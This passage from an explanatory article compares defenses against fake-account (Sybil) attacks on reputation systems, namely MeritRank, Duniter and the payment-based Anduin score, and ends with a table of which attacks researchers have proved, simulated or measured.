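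### Discounting distant trust

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) tries to limit what an attacker gains from fake accounts instead of identifying them. It uses random walks, and one of its settings, transitivity decay, ends each walk with some probability at every step. *Web3Recommend* (2023) explains that this limits attacks in which fake accounts pass trust along a chain.

Personalized PageRank already has a 15% chance of restarting at each step. If Ana raised it to 40%, the fakes' joint share would fall from 0.36% to 0.18%, and at most 18 of them could pass the 0.01% cutoff. But this would also narrow her view of the network, because someone five steps away would lose more than half of an already tiny score.

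A second setting, connectivity decay, reduces the scores of accounts that trust can reach only through a single intermediary. This lowers the scores of all the fakes behind Ben, but it would also lower Dev's, because only Chloe connects him to Ana. Each of the 199 real friends of friends in the example depends on just one of Ana's contacts, so all of their scores would fall. The attacker can avoid the penalty by getting a fake a second follower from another part of the network, which may be easier for a polished fake than for a shy newcomer.

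In experiments on interaction records from MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency project, Nasrulin and colleagues found that the two settings limited the gains from fake accounts. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) reports that the simple form of a third setting, which makes reputation fade over time, can favor new reputation over old. This would help an attacker who has just gained a burst of followers.

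MeritRank conjectures but does not prove that no reputation system can be general-purpose, free of trusted parties and Sybil-resistant all at once.

### Limiting how many people a member can certify

Duniter is software for cryptocurrencies that pay every member a basic income, so a person with two accounts would be paid twice. In its first currency, Ğ1, a newcomer needs certifications from five members, and each member can certify at most 100 people. Most of the well-connected members must also be within five steps of the newcomer.

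In *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, Isenmann (2025) found that a group of members could, in the worst case, create about 20 billion fakes under a simplified version of these rules, because fakes can certify more fakes. This worst case would require every well-connected member to have certified all the attackers.

Attackers could create far fewer fakes in the real network. Isenmann tested 100,000 random groups of five drawn from Ğ1's 2,590 members as of April 2020. Most groups could create around 100 fakes, because five attackers have 500 certifications between them and each fake needs five. The next generation of fakes is usually too far from the well-connected members to qualify. A few groups could create about 1,500.

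A more efficient attack could exceed these figures, because Isenmann deliberately tested a simple, inefficient strategy. But the analysis also ignored waiting times. Ğ1 members can issue only one certification every five days, so creating those first 100 fakes would take about 500 days. That would slow a burst considerably, but Portal Kombat has shown that some attackers are willing to wait.

The distance rule also prevents honest people at the edge of the network from bringing in friends. Because Duniter removes members who no longer meet the rule, Isenmann warns that attackers could push honest members out by creating enough well-connected fake accounts. The analysis didn't measure how easily attackers could do this.

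### Making influence cost money

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built a score from payments in a marketplace where AI agents buy online services. Its data covered 66 million payments worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent.

To rate a new seller for a buyer, Anduin finds other customers of the sellers that buyer has already paid and checks where else they spend money. An attacker can create a million fake customers who all pay the attacker's own shop, but they count only if they also pay sellers the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues proved that the shop's rating can't exceed the total the fake customers pay those honest sellers.

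They then calculated that putting a fake seller at the top of the list for each of 813 buyers would cost $8,259 (about $10 per buyer) with the best version of Anduin, compared with $358 for a method that simply counted shared customers. The two methods were about equally good at predicting which new seller a buyer would choose next. Reaching the top of the list for the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost only $291.

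The proof assumes that the attacker runs none of the sellers the buyer already pays and has no honest customers. A dishonest seller with a popular product breaks this assumption, much as X1 does by winning a real follower. The true cost may also be lower than the simulated cost, because the attacker may have a use for the services the fake customers buy.

An earlier proposal for the same kind of marketplace, *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025), weights each payment by the payer's reputation. In one example, 10,000 new wallets pay a spam service $10,000, but a service paid $5,000 by 50 reputable customers ranks higher. Shi and Joo didn't test the method against attackers, who could try to buy or steal reputable wallets.

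Nostr's zaps could support a score like Anduin's, although nobody has tested one on a social network. Fake accounts would have to send money to people Ana had already zapped. That would deter some spammers, but a state-backed operation could pay, and Ana's contacts would earn money from the attack. Farah would have no score until she received a zap from someone connected to Ana by payments.

### Which attacks have researchers tested?

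In the table, "proved" means the result follows mathematically from the method's assumptions. "Simulated" means the attack was invented, even if the graph was real, and "measured" means the result comes from actual fake accounts on a real network. A "follower" is a member who certifies the attacker in Duniter and an honest customer in Anduin.

| Defense | More fakes behind the same followers | More real followers | Stolen or targeted trusted accounts | Human-like links among fakes | Lowering real people's scores |
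|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized PageRank | Proved: joint share capped, but one helper lifts X1 | Proved: fakes' share can grow with each follower | Proved: fakes can take all the trust an account passes on | Proved: joint share still capped | Simulated: withdrawing links has little effect |
| Hitting time | Proved: no gain for X1 | Proved: fakes' scores can grow with each follower | Proved: damage depends on the stolen account's score | Proved: no gain for X1 | Proved: loss limited by the attacker's score |
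| SybilFence | Simulated: 4,800 fakes behind 200 | Simulated: small loss of accuracy | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| SybilFrame | Simulated: accuracy improves | Measured: catches 51% of fakes on Twitter | Simulated: links to seeds have no effect; theft untested | Untested | Untested |
| MeritRank | Simulated: gain limited | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Duniter | Simulated: usually about 100 fakes from five members | Proved: billions of fakes in the worst case | Simulated: five stolen accounts equal five attackers | Untested | Untested |
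| Anduin | Proved: no gain without paying honest sellers | Untested | Untested | Proved: no gain without paying honest sellers | Untested |
| Trained graph detectors | Untested | Simulated: accuracy falls by up to 50 points, with no consent needed for links | Simulated: one detector still beats other methods | Simulated: accuracy usually falls | Untested |
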